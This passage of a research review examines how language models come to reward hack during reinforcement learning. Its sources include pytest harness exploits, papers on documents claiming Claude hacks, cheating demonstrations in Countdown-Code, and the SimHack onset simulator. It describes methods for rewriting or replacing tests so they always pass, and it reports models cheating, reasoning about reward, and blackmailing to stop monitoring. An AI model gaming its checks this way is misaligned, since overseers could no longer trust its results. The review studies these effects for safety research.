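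The controls' low pass rates are more informative than the copying rates. Both kinds of control passed the leaky harness so rarely that Hu and colleagues had to give them extra attempts to collect enough passing submissions. Any successful exploit passes the harness, so successful exploits seem to have stayed rare in both models after reinforcement learning without the documents.

This is the best evidence from the three experiments that the documents changed what models learned from reinforcement learning. It would be stronger if it covered all four models and included a direct comparison of exploit rates throughout training. It also doesn't show whether the documents had this effect because they explained the techniques or because they brought up cheating in general.

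The small nonzero rates for the documents-only models suggest that a few of their submissions contained exploits. This fits Golechha and colleagues' finding that document-trained models very rarely used exploits before reinforcement learning. However, the 2.1% rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is uncertain because its standard deviation across three runs was 1.8 percentage points.

Documents can make training almost certain to sample an exploit that it would otherwise probably miss, even if the exploit's starting rate remains low. Suppose the documents raise that rate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 attempts would probably find no exploits at either rate. But if each of the 500 steps samples 32 rollouts for each of 64 problems, the run contains about a million rollouts. It would have about a 10% chance of sampling the exploit at the lower rate, and would be expected to sample it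 about 100 times at the higher rate. If the batch size of 64 instead counts individual rollouts, the run contains 32,000, and the chance of sampling at least one exploit rises from 0.3% to 96%.

### The comparisons that are missing

The control without documents is important because an exploit that appears after document training might have appeared anyway. Some models learn exploits without any planted knowledge. *Steering RL Training*, for instance, presents an environment in which Qwen3-4B learns to reward hack during reinforcement learning without being explicitly trained or prompted to do so.

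| Comparison | What it would test | What the three experiments provide |
|---|---|---|
| Same reinforcement learning without documents, with no exploits in the prompt | Whether the model would find the exploits anyway | Hu and colleagues have this for two models, but measured copying |
| Same reinforcement learning without documents, with exploits in the prompt | Whether documents add anything to a description | *Shallow Beliefs* has this for one model |
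| Documents without reinforcement learning | Whether the documents alone make exploits common | Golechha and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both found exploits rare |
| The same amount of text on an unrelated subject | Whether any extra training would have the same effect | None |
| Documents that explain only one exploit | Whether the effect is specific to the exploit described | None |

Both Golechha and colleagues and Jose and Stastny also trained models in environments where the exploits did not work. They used this baseline to test whether learning to exploit a harness makes a model misbehave in other situations. The baseline can't show where the knowledge of an exploit came from, because no model can earn a reward for an exploit there, however well it knows the technique.

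Training a model on documents about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would show how much of the effect came from changes that have nothing to do with the documents' content. Two passes over tens of thousands of documents may, for example, make a base model worse at solving problems honestly. If honest solutions became rarer, exploits would earn larger advantages and might spread faster.

The most useful missing experiment would vary which exploit the documents explain. Researchers could train three copies of the same base model, each on documents about a different exploit: the early exit, the always-equal object or report rewriting. All three would then run in the same harness with the same prompt. If each copy came to favour the exploit in its own documents, this would be strong evidence that specific knowledge affects which exploit a model learns. If all three favoured the early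 exit, it would be more likely that the documents had made the models more inclined to cheat in general, and that the models had settled on the easiest method.

The existing experiments can't show whether knowledge of a particular exploit leads a model to choose it, because each set of documents covers several exploits or discusses reward hacking in general. They test the somewhat different question of whether documents about reward hacking lead to more or earlier exploits.

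### Why the same documents led to different exploits

Hu and colleagues gave the models the same documents, so the documents alone can't explain why Qwen2.5-Coder-14B favoured report rewriting while Gemma and Llama favoured the early exit. The recipe for generating the documents also covered the exploits evenly, with one of its seven facts about each.

The early exit takes one line of code, so ease of use would favour it. When the prompt described all three exploits, models trained with reinforcement learning mainly used early exits. Ease therefore fits the preferences of Gemma, Llama and the smaller Qwen model, but not Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's preference for report rewriting. Before training on the documents, that model rarely managed to write a working configuration file even on request, so report rewriting was probably not its easiest option.

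Earlier training may have made the difference. Qwen2.5-Coder is a family of models specialised for code, and training on software projects could make them more likely to add a test configuration file. The smaller Qwen model, from the same family, still favoured the early exit, perhaps because it was less able to write a configuration file that worked. Both Qwen models might try the file equally often at the start of training, with only the larger one succeeding often enough for training to reinforce it. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

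The prompt's hint that pytest automatically loads any extra files may have helped too. All four models had this hint, so it can't by itself explain why they differed. It could still have made report rewriting more likely in a model that had learned the rest of the technique from the documents and could carry it out.

How the model acquires its knowledge may also affect which exploit it learns. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B favoured report rewriting after document training, whereas the runs with all three exploits in the prompt mainly led to early exits. A prompt lists every exploit, so the model can choose the easiest, but after document training it must first recall one. The comparison is confounded, though, because the prompted runs also began from the developers' own instruction-tuned models, used 16 rollouts per problem instead of 32, and had no KL penalty.

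Chance could also explain the difference, because the comparison appears to rest on one reinforcement learning run for each document-trained model, and the outcome can vary between runs when two exploits have similar starting rates. If all four models had the same 75% chance of settling on the early exit and 25% chance of settling on report rewriting, exactly three of them would settle on the early exit 42% of the time.

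Researchers could tell chance from a real difference by measuring how often each document-trained model uses each exploit before reinforcement learning, then repeating the training with several seeds. If Qwen2.5-Coder-14B used the configuration file more often than the early exit before reinforcement learning and came to favour it on every seed, its starting rates would explain its choice. If it settled on the early exit in some runs, the same knowledge, model and grader could produce more than one outcome, and the strong form of the claim would be false.

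## Documents that say models are prone to reward hacking

Much of what people write about reward hacking describes how AI models behave without explaining how to carry out an exploit. A news story may report that a chatbot cheated on its tests, and a research paper may conclude that models often exploit their graders. A language model trained on such text wouldn't learn from it that pytest loads a configuration file, for example, but it might come to behave the way the text describes. That would change how willing the model is to use an exploit, or how readily it thinks about the grader, but not which exploits it can carry out.

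### Acting on facts that the prompt does not mention

A general statement about AI models can affect how a model attempts a coding problem only if the model uses a fact that isn't in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion through non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the context window, the text the model is processing. In his example, a user asks who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and tells the model to answer immediately. To answer correctly, the model has to recall her birth year and then that year's winner without writing either step down.

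In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can act on descriptions of themselves. They finetuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They then asked each model to reply as a chatbot whose replies it had never seen. After training on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before finetuning. With 300 paraphrases instead of copies, it reached 17%. Models were better at recalling a description than at acting on it. When the prompt identified a chatbot only indirectly, for example by its maker, the model had to combine information from two documents, and the best score was 9%.

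The same paper contains a small reinforcement learning experiment that bears directly on exploits. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to write film reviews, with a reward for positive sentiment (between 0 and 1) and a much larger one for writing in German:

$$R(y)=\text{sentiment}(y)+10\cdot\text{German}(y)$$

Here German(*y*) is 1 if the reply *y* is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 steps, models that had trained on the descriptions of Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. A control group trained on the same finetuning data without those descriptions, so the two datasets differed by less than 10%. The control group never discovered the German reward, and its average reward levelled off at about 0.95. These averages come from 50 runs per group.

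The descriptions stated only what Pangolin does and didn't mention rewards. LLaMA could already write German, and the descriptions were apparently enough for some early replies to be in German. The reward then made those replies common. This is a clearer comparison than any of the experiments with documents about pytest, because the two groups differed only in whether they had trained on one particular fact. But it is also much simpler, because the rewarded behaviour was easy to produce, its reward was ten times the most that an honest review could receive, and the descriptions named the behaviour exactly.

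Descriptions have less influence when they conflict with examples. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant refused all medical questions, and on statements that it should answer questions about certain body parts. The statements raised the log-odds of answering those questions by 0.58, which would turn a 1% chance into about 1.8%, although the paper gives the equivalent as 3%. In a second task, the influence of such statements grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters.

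### Documents stating that Claude does or does not reward hack

In January 2025, Nathan Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic applied this idea to reward hacking in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They describe the work as preliminary, and it is separate from the copying experiments by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues. For the reward hacking study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents about fictional versions of Anthropic's models. In one set (149.9 million tokens), Claude tries to maximise its reward and hacks whenever it can. In the other (92.3 million tokens), Claude puts the user's intent first and never hacks. Neither set contains a demonstration of hacking.

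The two sets use terms related to reward hacking and machine learning about equally often. Any text about reward hacking might make the topic more salient to a model, but if the two sets push behaviour in opposite directions, the cause must be their claims about Claude and not just their subject. The first set is larger because the researchers added three facts to it, such as the claim that a model focused on reward will naturally come to hack it. Most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens of training, so the extra text probably mattered little.

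Nathan Hu and colleagues trained several pretrained models on each set for three passes. Four were models of different sizes from an internal series, and another was a base version of Haiku, Anthropic's small model. The researchers then gave the models office-style tasks, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone, that gave them a slight incentive to cheat. The prompt included examples of good behaviour and told the model that nobody would oversee its scratchpad, where it reasons before answering. A second model judged whether each response met a criterion for hacking, such as exaggerating the phone's features.

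The last two rows of the table come from a separate test of Haiku, after a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers.

| Measure | No documents | Claude hacks | Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
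| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Attempts to overwrite tests, Haiku | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Successful overwrites, Haiku | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |

The results for hacking were less consistent across the other sizes. In the second-largest model of the series, labelled L, the documents about a hacking Claude did not increase hacking, and the researchers do not know why. In the smallest, labelled S, the documents about an honest Claude did not reduce hacking. That model already strayed from the task in 10–15% of its responses, which may have hidden any improvement. The criteria for hacking are also loose. A harmless response could meet the criterion for pretentious language in a description, so some of the 4–5% hacking rate measured without documents may not be cheating.

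The researchers found a clearer pattern when they looked for reasoning about reward in the scratchpads. The documents about a hacking Claude increased such reasoning in every model, and by more in larger ones. In the largest model, the documents about an honest Claude also increased it, by a quarter as much. Some of these documents state that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, so they too associate Claude with seeking reward.

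The test for overwriting is the closest to the exploits in the pytest experiments. Haiku saw simple Python problems and the code that would grade its answers, including comments explaining that a submission could replace the test function. Because the prompt supplied the method, the documents could affect only whether Haiku used it. The documents made attempts 4.5 times as common, but the rate stayed below 1 in 1,000.

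In reinforcement learning with 1,024 rollouts per step, a success rate of 0.03% gives about one success every three steps. Haiku without the documents attempted overwrites in 0.02% of cases, and if a third of its attempts also worked, it would succeed about once every 15 steps. A run of a few hundred steps would almost certainly sample the exploit with or without the documents, though the documents would make the first success come sooner.

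A general claim that models hack also gives a model no reason to prefer one exploit to another. Suppose it makes exploits A, B and C from the earlier calculation each 4.5 times as common. A is still 100 times as common as B, but C, the rarest, becomes easier to find. The chance of sampling it at least once in 1,000 steps rises from 10% to about 37%. The film-review experiment was different because its descriptions named the rewarded behaviour.

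### What later training removed

Developers do not normally release a model straight after document training, so Nathan Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models more realistic post-training. They used either supervised learning from example conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Every version of this post-training reduced attempts to overwrite tests to zero, or so close that the difference could be noise. The post-training also removed the increase in deception that the documents about a hacking Claude had caused, except that one version of reinforcement learning left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

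Milder effects sometimes survived post-training. The model trained on documents about a hacking Claude still hacked slightly more on the office-style tasks after every kind of post-training, although some of these differences may be due to chance. The documents about an honest Claude still reduced hacking after reinforcement learning but had no effect after supervised learning. The researchers saw similarly mixed results for political sycophancy, which means giving the answer that a user's stated politics suggest.

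They suggest that supervised learning removes more because its examples come from outside the model, which agrees with the earlier comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning. Developers usually apply both kinds of training in sequence, which would probably remove more than either alone.

A further experiment tested whether the documents' influence could return. The researchers started from models that had trained on the documents and then on examples of helpful conversations. After this training, all of them rarely reasoned about reward. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and ones that met the request only technically. Hacking increased in all the models, including those without document training, but the models trained on documents about a hacking Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents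 therefore had a lasting effect that reinforcement learning could bring out, though the researchers report a difference only in the models' reasoning, not in how often they hacked.

After document training, the models also earned lower scores in the reinforcement learning for helpful answers and wrote fewer correct Python functions. This loss of capability might itself lead to more hacking. It can't explain why one set of documents increased hacking and the other reduced it, but it is a reason to compare the two sets with each other and not only with the model that had no document training.

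### Stories in which an AI behaves well or badly

Two larger experiments used documents about AI behaviour in general, with less focus on reward hacking. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of these models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a temptation, such as a chance to deceive its developers. The AI gives in to the temptation in one version of the documents and resists it in another. The researchers then asked the finished models how an AI assistant would act in similar scenarios, each with one good and one bad option.

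Documents that showed the AI giving in raised the share of bad choices from 45% to 51% on questions that matched the documents. The share stayed at 40% on textbook questions, for which the researchers had generated no documents. Random guessing would give 50%, so the rise to 51% could mean that the model's choices had become less consistent rather than that it had learned to expect bad behaviour. Documents that showed the AI resisting had a far larger effect, lowering the share to 9% on the matching questions and 6% on the textbook questions.

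After supervised finetuning and preference tuning, the model trained on the bad examples chose badly less often than the model without synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clearer concept of it. The good examples still helped after this tuning. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them.

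OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) repeats this with a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Tomek Korbak and colleagues trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI (roughly 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of their documents about misbehaving AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but no safety training that might have hidden the documents' effects.

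On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. In more varied conversations, the two document-trained copies mostly scored about the same, and each did at least as well as the copy without documents. On tasks where the model acts over many steps, the copies' average scores did not differ significantly. These tasks included coding problems with impossible requirements, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating. The documents about misbehaving AI therefore produced no clear general increase in cheating.

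OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document made alignment more salient, regardless of how the AI in the story behaved. That fits the conversation results, where documents about misbehaviour did not make the model worse. It doesn't fit Nathan Hu and colleagues' results, where the two sets had opposite effects in the most capable models. Either the content of the documents or the amount of further training could explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues used documents that made direct claims about Claude and reward hacking, whereas OpenAI's stories covered many kinds of misbehaviour by many fictional systems. Hu and colleagues also found the largest differences in models that had received little or no further training.

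### Documents that praise reward hacking

Documents can also describe reward hacking as acceptable instead of predicting it, as the roughly 200 million tokens of synthetic text in *Shallow Beliefs* do. Other researchers had found that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become misaligned in unrelated situations, and that a prompt calling the hacks acceptable can prevent this misalignment. Jose and Stastny hoped their documents would act as a similar inoculation by teaching the model in advance that hacking is acceptable.

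After document training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave favourable answers about reward hacking when asked directly. It did so more often than the original model, even when Jose and Stastny warned it in a system prompt that its recent training contained something false. It also gave higher ratings to examples of hacking from the reinforcement learning runs, whether they presented the examples as its own work or another model's.

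The attitude did not prevent the wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny measured this misalignment with an automated auditor and two scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for misconduct. Models that learned to hack after document training had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents. Models trained on the documents learned to hack faster, but both groups ended at about the same hack rate, so the final hack rate does not explain the gap in scores.

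Some of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because document training alone made the model behave much worse in the blackmail scenario. Excluding that scenario, the two models started with similar scores, 0.298 with documents and 0.265 without. Learning to hack then raised the score by 0.134 for the model trained on documents and by only 0.033 for the other. Training on documents that praised hacking had therefore made the side effects of learning to hack worse.

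The documents that link reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, had the intended effect. Llama gave substantially more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it had both trained on these documents and learned to hack, but not after either step alone. The documents total 59 million tokens, and one of them imitates a museum label reporting a strong correlation across 137 models.

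Jose and Stastny's explanation is that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. Ordinary pretraining presumably links reward hacking with bad behaviour, and further text about hacking may have strengthened that link despite its approving tone. The set that failed was more than three times as large as the set that worked, so the amount of text does not explain the difference. But the two sets also differed in subject and in how specific their claims were, and both experiments used a single model and environment. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that documents can steer later learning. It reports that two models with identical alignment finetuning can adopt different values if they first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

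### Whether writing about reward hacking makes models hack

People who worry that published discussions of AI misbehaviour will encourage it call the problem self-fulfilling misalignment. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, as calling it still "pretty hypothetical". Applied to reward hacking, the argument needs six premises:

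1. Ordinary training text often states that AI models hack their rewards.
2. A model learns these statements.
3. It applies them to itself.
4. It hacks more as a result.
5. The effect survives later training, or reinforcement learning brings it back.
6. The amount and mixture of text in ordinary pretraining are enough for all this.

Research papers and news stories that say models are prone to reward hacking are easy to find, but it is less clear how common such statements are in pretraining data. Tice and colleagues' keyword filter flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, but it looked for any discussion of AI and for hostile non-human characters, so the figure doesn't indicate how much of the text is about reward hacking.

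Models can also learn the statements in these documents. The Llama model in *Shallow Beliefs* defended claims from its training documents when challenged. The experiments with invented chatbots suggest that models learn a claim better when it is repeated in different words, as happens in ordinary writing about a well-known subject.

It is harder to show that a model applies the statements to itself. Nathan Hu and colleagues' documents made it easy for the model to do so by naming Claude as Anthropic's flagship model. Ordinary text is more often about another company's model or AI in general, and the invented chatbots were harder to imitate when the model had to work out which description applied. The best evidence that a name isn't necessary comes from the consequentialism documents, which describe a tendency of AI models in general. Llama developed this tendency after it learned to hack.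 But the argument requires a model to start hacking because it is an AI, and Llama was already hacking when it took on a trait that the documents associate with hacking.

The strongest evidence that training on these documents makes models hack more comes from Nathan Hu and colleagues' paired document sets. The largest model hacked 2.6 times as often after training on documents about a hacking Claude as after training on documents about an honest one. But hacking didn't increase in every model, and much of it was mild, such as exaggerating a product's merits. OpenAI's result on impossible coding tasks is only weak evidence against a broad effect, because the documents used were mostly about other kinds of misbehaviour.

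Whether the effect lasts depends on what later training rewards. Post-training that rewarded good conduct or supplied examples of it removed most of the increase in hacking. Reinforcement learning with a grader that accepts hacks could instead increase hacking, because it reinforces any successful hacks the model still samples. In the German-language experiment, it made a habit described in the documents dominant. In Nathan Hu and colleagues' version, however, models that weren't trained on the documents also learned to hack, so the documents were not necessary.

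The premise about ordinary amounts of text has the least support. Nathan Hu and colleagues trained on 149.9 million tokens three times, or about 450 million tokens in total, at the end of pretraining. Nearly all of that text supported the same few claims. They call this volume a key limitation of their work. They saw changes after the first 16 training steps, or about 14 million tokens, but that text was just as concentrated. Real discussions of reward hacking are scattered among unrelated text, and many describe how developers prevent it.

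Tice and colleagues spread their documents throughout training, which is more realistic. They used about 5.5 billion tokens of stories about misbehaving AI, some 37 times the size of the set about a hacking Claude, and still found only a six-point rise that did not extend to new questions. However, a small share of such documents can still be harmful. When Jose and Stastny diluted their documents to about 1,500 among some 148,000 ordinary ones, the model's misalignment score before reinforcement learning was no lower than with the full set. Almost all of the increase in that score came from the blackmail scenario, and they did not report whether the diluted documents affected how soon the model learned to hack.

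## Exploits learned without added documents

A model doesn't need planted documents to learn an exploit. Wong, Engels and Nanda built their coding environment to study reward hacking that arises from training alone. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B gets a medium or hard problem from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The loophole is that the model can replace the test function. The prompt names run_tests() as the function that will evaluate the solution, and if the model defines its own run_tests(), the grader calls that version.

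Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited this loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. Each training step used 256 rollouts, so at that rate an attempt would appear about once every four steps. In every run without an intervention, exploits outnumbered correct solutions within about 80–100 steps. After 200 steps, the model exploited the loophole in 79% of its responses to the evaluation problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. The evaluation prompts used other names for the function, so the model had learned a method rather than a single name. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never replaced the test function.

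Some replacement functions returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and others tested only the examples in the problem statement. The last kind can arise without any intent to cheat, because programmers often include a few tests with their code. A model with this habit might write run_tests() because the prompt mentioned it, and a wrong solution would then pass its weak tests. The researchers doubt that Qwen was merely confused, since the behaviour was so rare before training. When they explained in the prompt that the function raises an error if any test fails, the exploit rate after training was only about 21%. Confusion may therefore explain some of the behaviour, although they ran this variant only once.

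One of their interventions shows how such a habit could lead to the exploit. The researchers used a perfectly accurate detector to remove every successful exploit from the training updates. The model still tried to replace the test function more and more often, and its exploit rate rose to 0.9%. Correct solutions that also defined run_tests() still earned full reward, so training could keep reinforcing the habit of replacing the function.

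### Coding knowledge and prompts as sources

In this environment, the function's name is in the prompt, and it is ordinary coding knowledge that a later definition in Python replaces an earlier one. Trial and error then reveals that replacing the function is rewarded. Other models learn exploits from demonstrations, which are finetuning examples whose responses already use an exploit.

Ordinary coding knowledge can be enough for a model to learn even the three pytest exploits. When Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, the prompt contained only a programming problem and didn't mention the tests or their weaknesses. Exploits still rose to about 65% of the model's submissions. At around step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy with a grader that left only one of the three loopholes open. Sixty steps later, the remaining exploit made up 61%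 of submissions when it was the always-equal object, 54% when it was the configuration file, and 49% when it was the early exit.

This appears to conflict with the control runs by Hu and colleagues, in which a Qwen2.5-Coder-14B model without document training rarely passed the leaky harness even after reinforcement learning. Differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Hu and colleagues chose hard problems and gave the main reward only for a full pass. Beigi and colleagues rewarded the model in proportion to the tests it passed, and at its best their model passed the complete tests about half the time. Partial credit may have kept the model producing working code while it came across the exploits by chance. If so, the control runs show that documents were necessary under Hu and colleagues' conditions, but not that these exploits generally require them.

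A prompt can supply the whole technique. When Hu and colleagues described the three mechanisms in the system prompt, all four of their models learned to pass the leaky harness, but their pass rate under the strict evaluator stayed near zero.

### A few cheating demonstrations

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested what happens when demonstrations of cheating slip into finetuning data by accident. In their task, which is based on a number game, the model must combine a list of numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make a target, using each number exactly once. It can edit two Python files, one with the problem and a blank for the answer, and the other with the test. It can therefore cheat by changing the target to something it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that it always reports success.

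The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini produce about 16,000 worked solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter training data. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, passed only because o4-mini had cheated. The researchers finetuned smaller models on all 15,599 and then ran GRPO with the same test as the reward.

Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B also learned to cheat after finetuning on worked solutions that included a few cheating examples. Both started with cheating rates near zero and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. The cheating examples were the cause, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of problems honestly when the researchers removed those examples and repeated the training.

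It may have helped that o4-mini tended to cheat when it could not find a correct answer. If the finetuned models learned to do the same, their cheating would have been concentrated on the problems they usually failed. The overall cheating rate could then be near zero even if the rate was much higher on those problems, where a lone success gets the largest advantage.

The same demonstrations did not affect every model. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the finetuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that cheated. When that share was 5%, or 100 examples, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time. The full set had contained nearly twice as many cheating examples, but they made up a much smaller share of it. For this model, the share of cheating examples seems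 to have mattered more than their number.

The demonstrations may also have determined how the model cheated. After finetuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, one of the ways o4-mini had cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without demonstrations, always changed the target and never the test. This is among the most direct signs that earlier training affects which exploit a model learns, but the two models also differ in size. A cleaner comparison would put the same model through reinforcement learning with and without the demonstrations and classify its exploits.

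Some of what the models learned was not specific to one way of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues also gave them HumanEval, a set of ordinary Python problems, with up to three of the tests visible. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The models mostly cheated by hardcoding answers from the visible tests, which neither form of cheating in the number game involves.

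### Rewards that no document describes

Trial and error is easiest to isolate when the exploit is arbitrary. In the experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the model wrote short pieces of prose and earned a hidden bonus whenever they contained a certain word. Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted model training, never told the model about the bonus, and no document could have described it. With a hidden weight *w*, the reward was

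$$r=(1-w)\times\text{score on the stated task}+w\times\text{keyword bonus}$$

The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128. In one set of runs the model had to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
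|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Pretraining knowledge still affects the outcome here, although not knowledge about rewards. "Whisper" is common because the model has read many stories about forests. When several words earned the bonus in the same run, those most strongly associated with forests became dominant first, as the theory of equally rewarded exploits predicts.

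Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no safe rarity threshold" and that rare exploits merely take longer to emerge. The experiment supports this only over a narrow range of starting rates. All the starting rates in the table match whole numbers of stories out of 640, so the rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single story, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. Each run had about 12,800 rollouts, if the batch size counts single responses, so a word that appeared in 1 story in 10 million would have had only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a run.

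"Tuesday" may also have spread slowly because it fits less easily into a forest story than "copper", which can be the colour of leaves or the metal of a key. To fit in a day of the week, the model had to write a different sort of story, and words such as "iron" and "river" also became more common. Two exploits with similar starting rates may therefore spread at different speeds because one requires more changes to the rest of the response.

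The difficulty of the stated task also affected how soon the model found the bonus. In these runs the rewarded word was "silver", and the model had to follow rules such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. It took 38 steps for half of the model's responses to contain "silver" when it scored only if it followed every rule, which it almost never did. It took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, which the model followed from the beginning, and 77 steps with a moderately difficult task that the model could steadily get better at.

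The formula for the GRPO advantage shows how this could happen. Suppose one response in a group of 16 contains the keyword, and all 16 get the same score on the stated task because it is too easy or too hard. Only the keyword then makes the rewards vary, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, and the response gets the maximum advantage of about 3.9 even if *w* is tiny. If *w* is 0.1 and the task scores instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the keyword adds only about 0.5 to the response's advantage, and most of the update concerns the task.

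This mechanism can make a sensible precaution backfire. Prime Intellect added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", so using "silver" broke the task's rules. The model adopted "silver" more readily, because the rule also made a good task score harder to reach. A system prompt that forbade writing about metals or metallic colours had a similar effect. The 1-billion-parameter model began to use "silver" regularly at step 41 instead of step 64, and a 3-billion-parameter model at step 53 instead of step 66. Mentioning metals may have made the models more likely to try the word. These are small models, and a gap of a dozen steps could be due to chance. The earlier experiments with prohibitions on reward hacking had the opposite result, but their prompts already described the exploits, so a prohibition could not introduce a new one.

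A model can also use trial and error within a single attempt, without further training. In one game in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the model plays ten rounds of Wordle and keeps a memory between rounds, while the answer is hidden somewhere it can reach. Models often won and lost several rounds before they found it. An agent that can explore its environment may discover an exploit that it would never have written from its training alone.

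### Predicting when exploits take over

In Prime Intellect's forest stories, the starting rate was a good guide to which bonus the model would find first, but the runs all used the same model and training method and differed only in the rewarded word. *SimHack*, by Junwei Deng, Alex Bie and Natalia Ponomareva, examines what happens when other factors vary too. Starting rates are hard to measure, and the importance-sampling estimates in EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* were far too low early in training. *SimHack* avoids that problem by sampling the starting model directly, 1,024 times on each problem in the overwriting environment.

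The 325 runs cover two sizes of Qwen3 and 33 combinations of settings, with more than 19 million rollouts in total. The onset of hacking is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits. A higher starting rate of exploits did not always mean an earlier onset. In runs from a single starting model that differed only in the order of the problems, four orders designed to delay hacking pushed the onset back by 97% on average, compared with four ordinary ones. The starting rate was identical in all eight cases, so it can't explain the difference.

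Exploits tended to start earlier when the easy problems came first. The researchers suggest that this is because the hard problems are then left for the end, when few honest solutions compete with the exploits. This agrees with Prime Intellect's finding about tasks that are too hard.

To predict the onset, the researchers used their simulator of correct, hacking and other rollouts, which ignores the model's billions of parameters. For problem *i*, it starts from the log-odds of an exploit against "anything else" before training, and adds an offset $\Delta_i$ that begins at zero:

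$$\ln\frac{p_{i,\text{hack}}(t)}{p_{i,\text{other}}(t)}=\ln\frac{p_{i,\text{hack}}(0)}{p_{i,\text{other}}(0)}+\Delta_i(t)$$

Correct solutions have their own offset. At each step the simulator draws random behaviours for the problems that are due, gives each simulated rollout a GRPO-style advantage and updates the offsets. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

$$\Delta_i(t+1)=\bigl(1+\eta\,A_i(t)\bigr)\,\Delta_i(t)+\eta\,b_i(t)$$

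Here η increases with the learning rate. The term $b_i$ is the direct effect of behaviours rewarded in the latest batch, including those on other problems, while $A_i$ strengthens or weakens any shift that has already built up. Suppose the initial probabilities on some problem are 1% for an exploit, 9% for correct solutions and 90% for everything else. If successes on other problems raise the exploit's offset to 3, and the offset for correct solutions stays at zero, the exploit's probability rises to about 17%. At an offset of 6 it is about 80%, even if the model has never used the exploit on this problem.

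With 992 problems and two tracked behaviours, there are nearly four million possible effects of one problem and behaviour on another. The simulator gives each pair of problem and behaviour a short list of numbers for the influence it sends and another for the influence it receives. It calculates the effect of one pair on another by multiplying the first pair's sending list by the second's receiving list, so it doesn't have to estimate each effect separately. The researchers fitted these numbers to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

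They then predicted the onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight combinations of settings. For each combination, they compared the median onset in 100 simulated runs with the median in real runs. The average error was 11.3%. When they used five real runs to predict the median of five others, the average error was 23.5%, because the onset varies by chance even between runs with the same settings.

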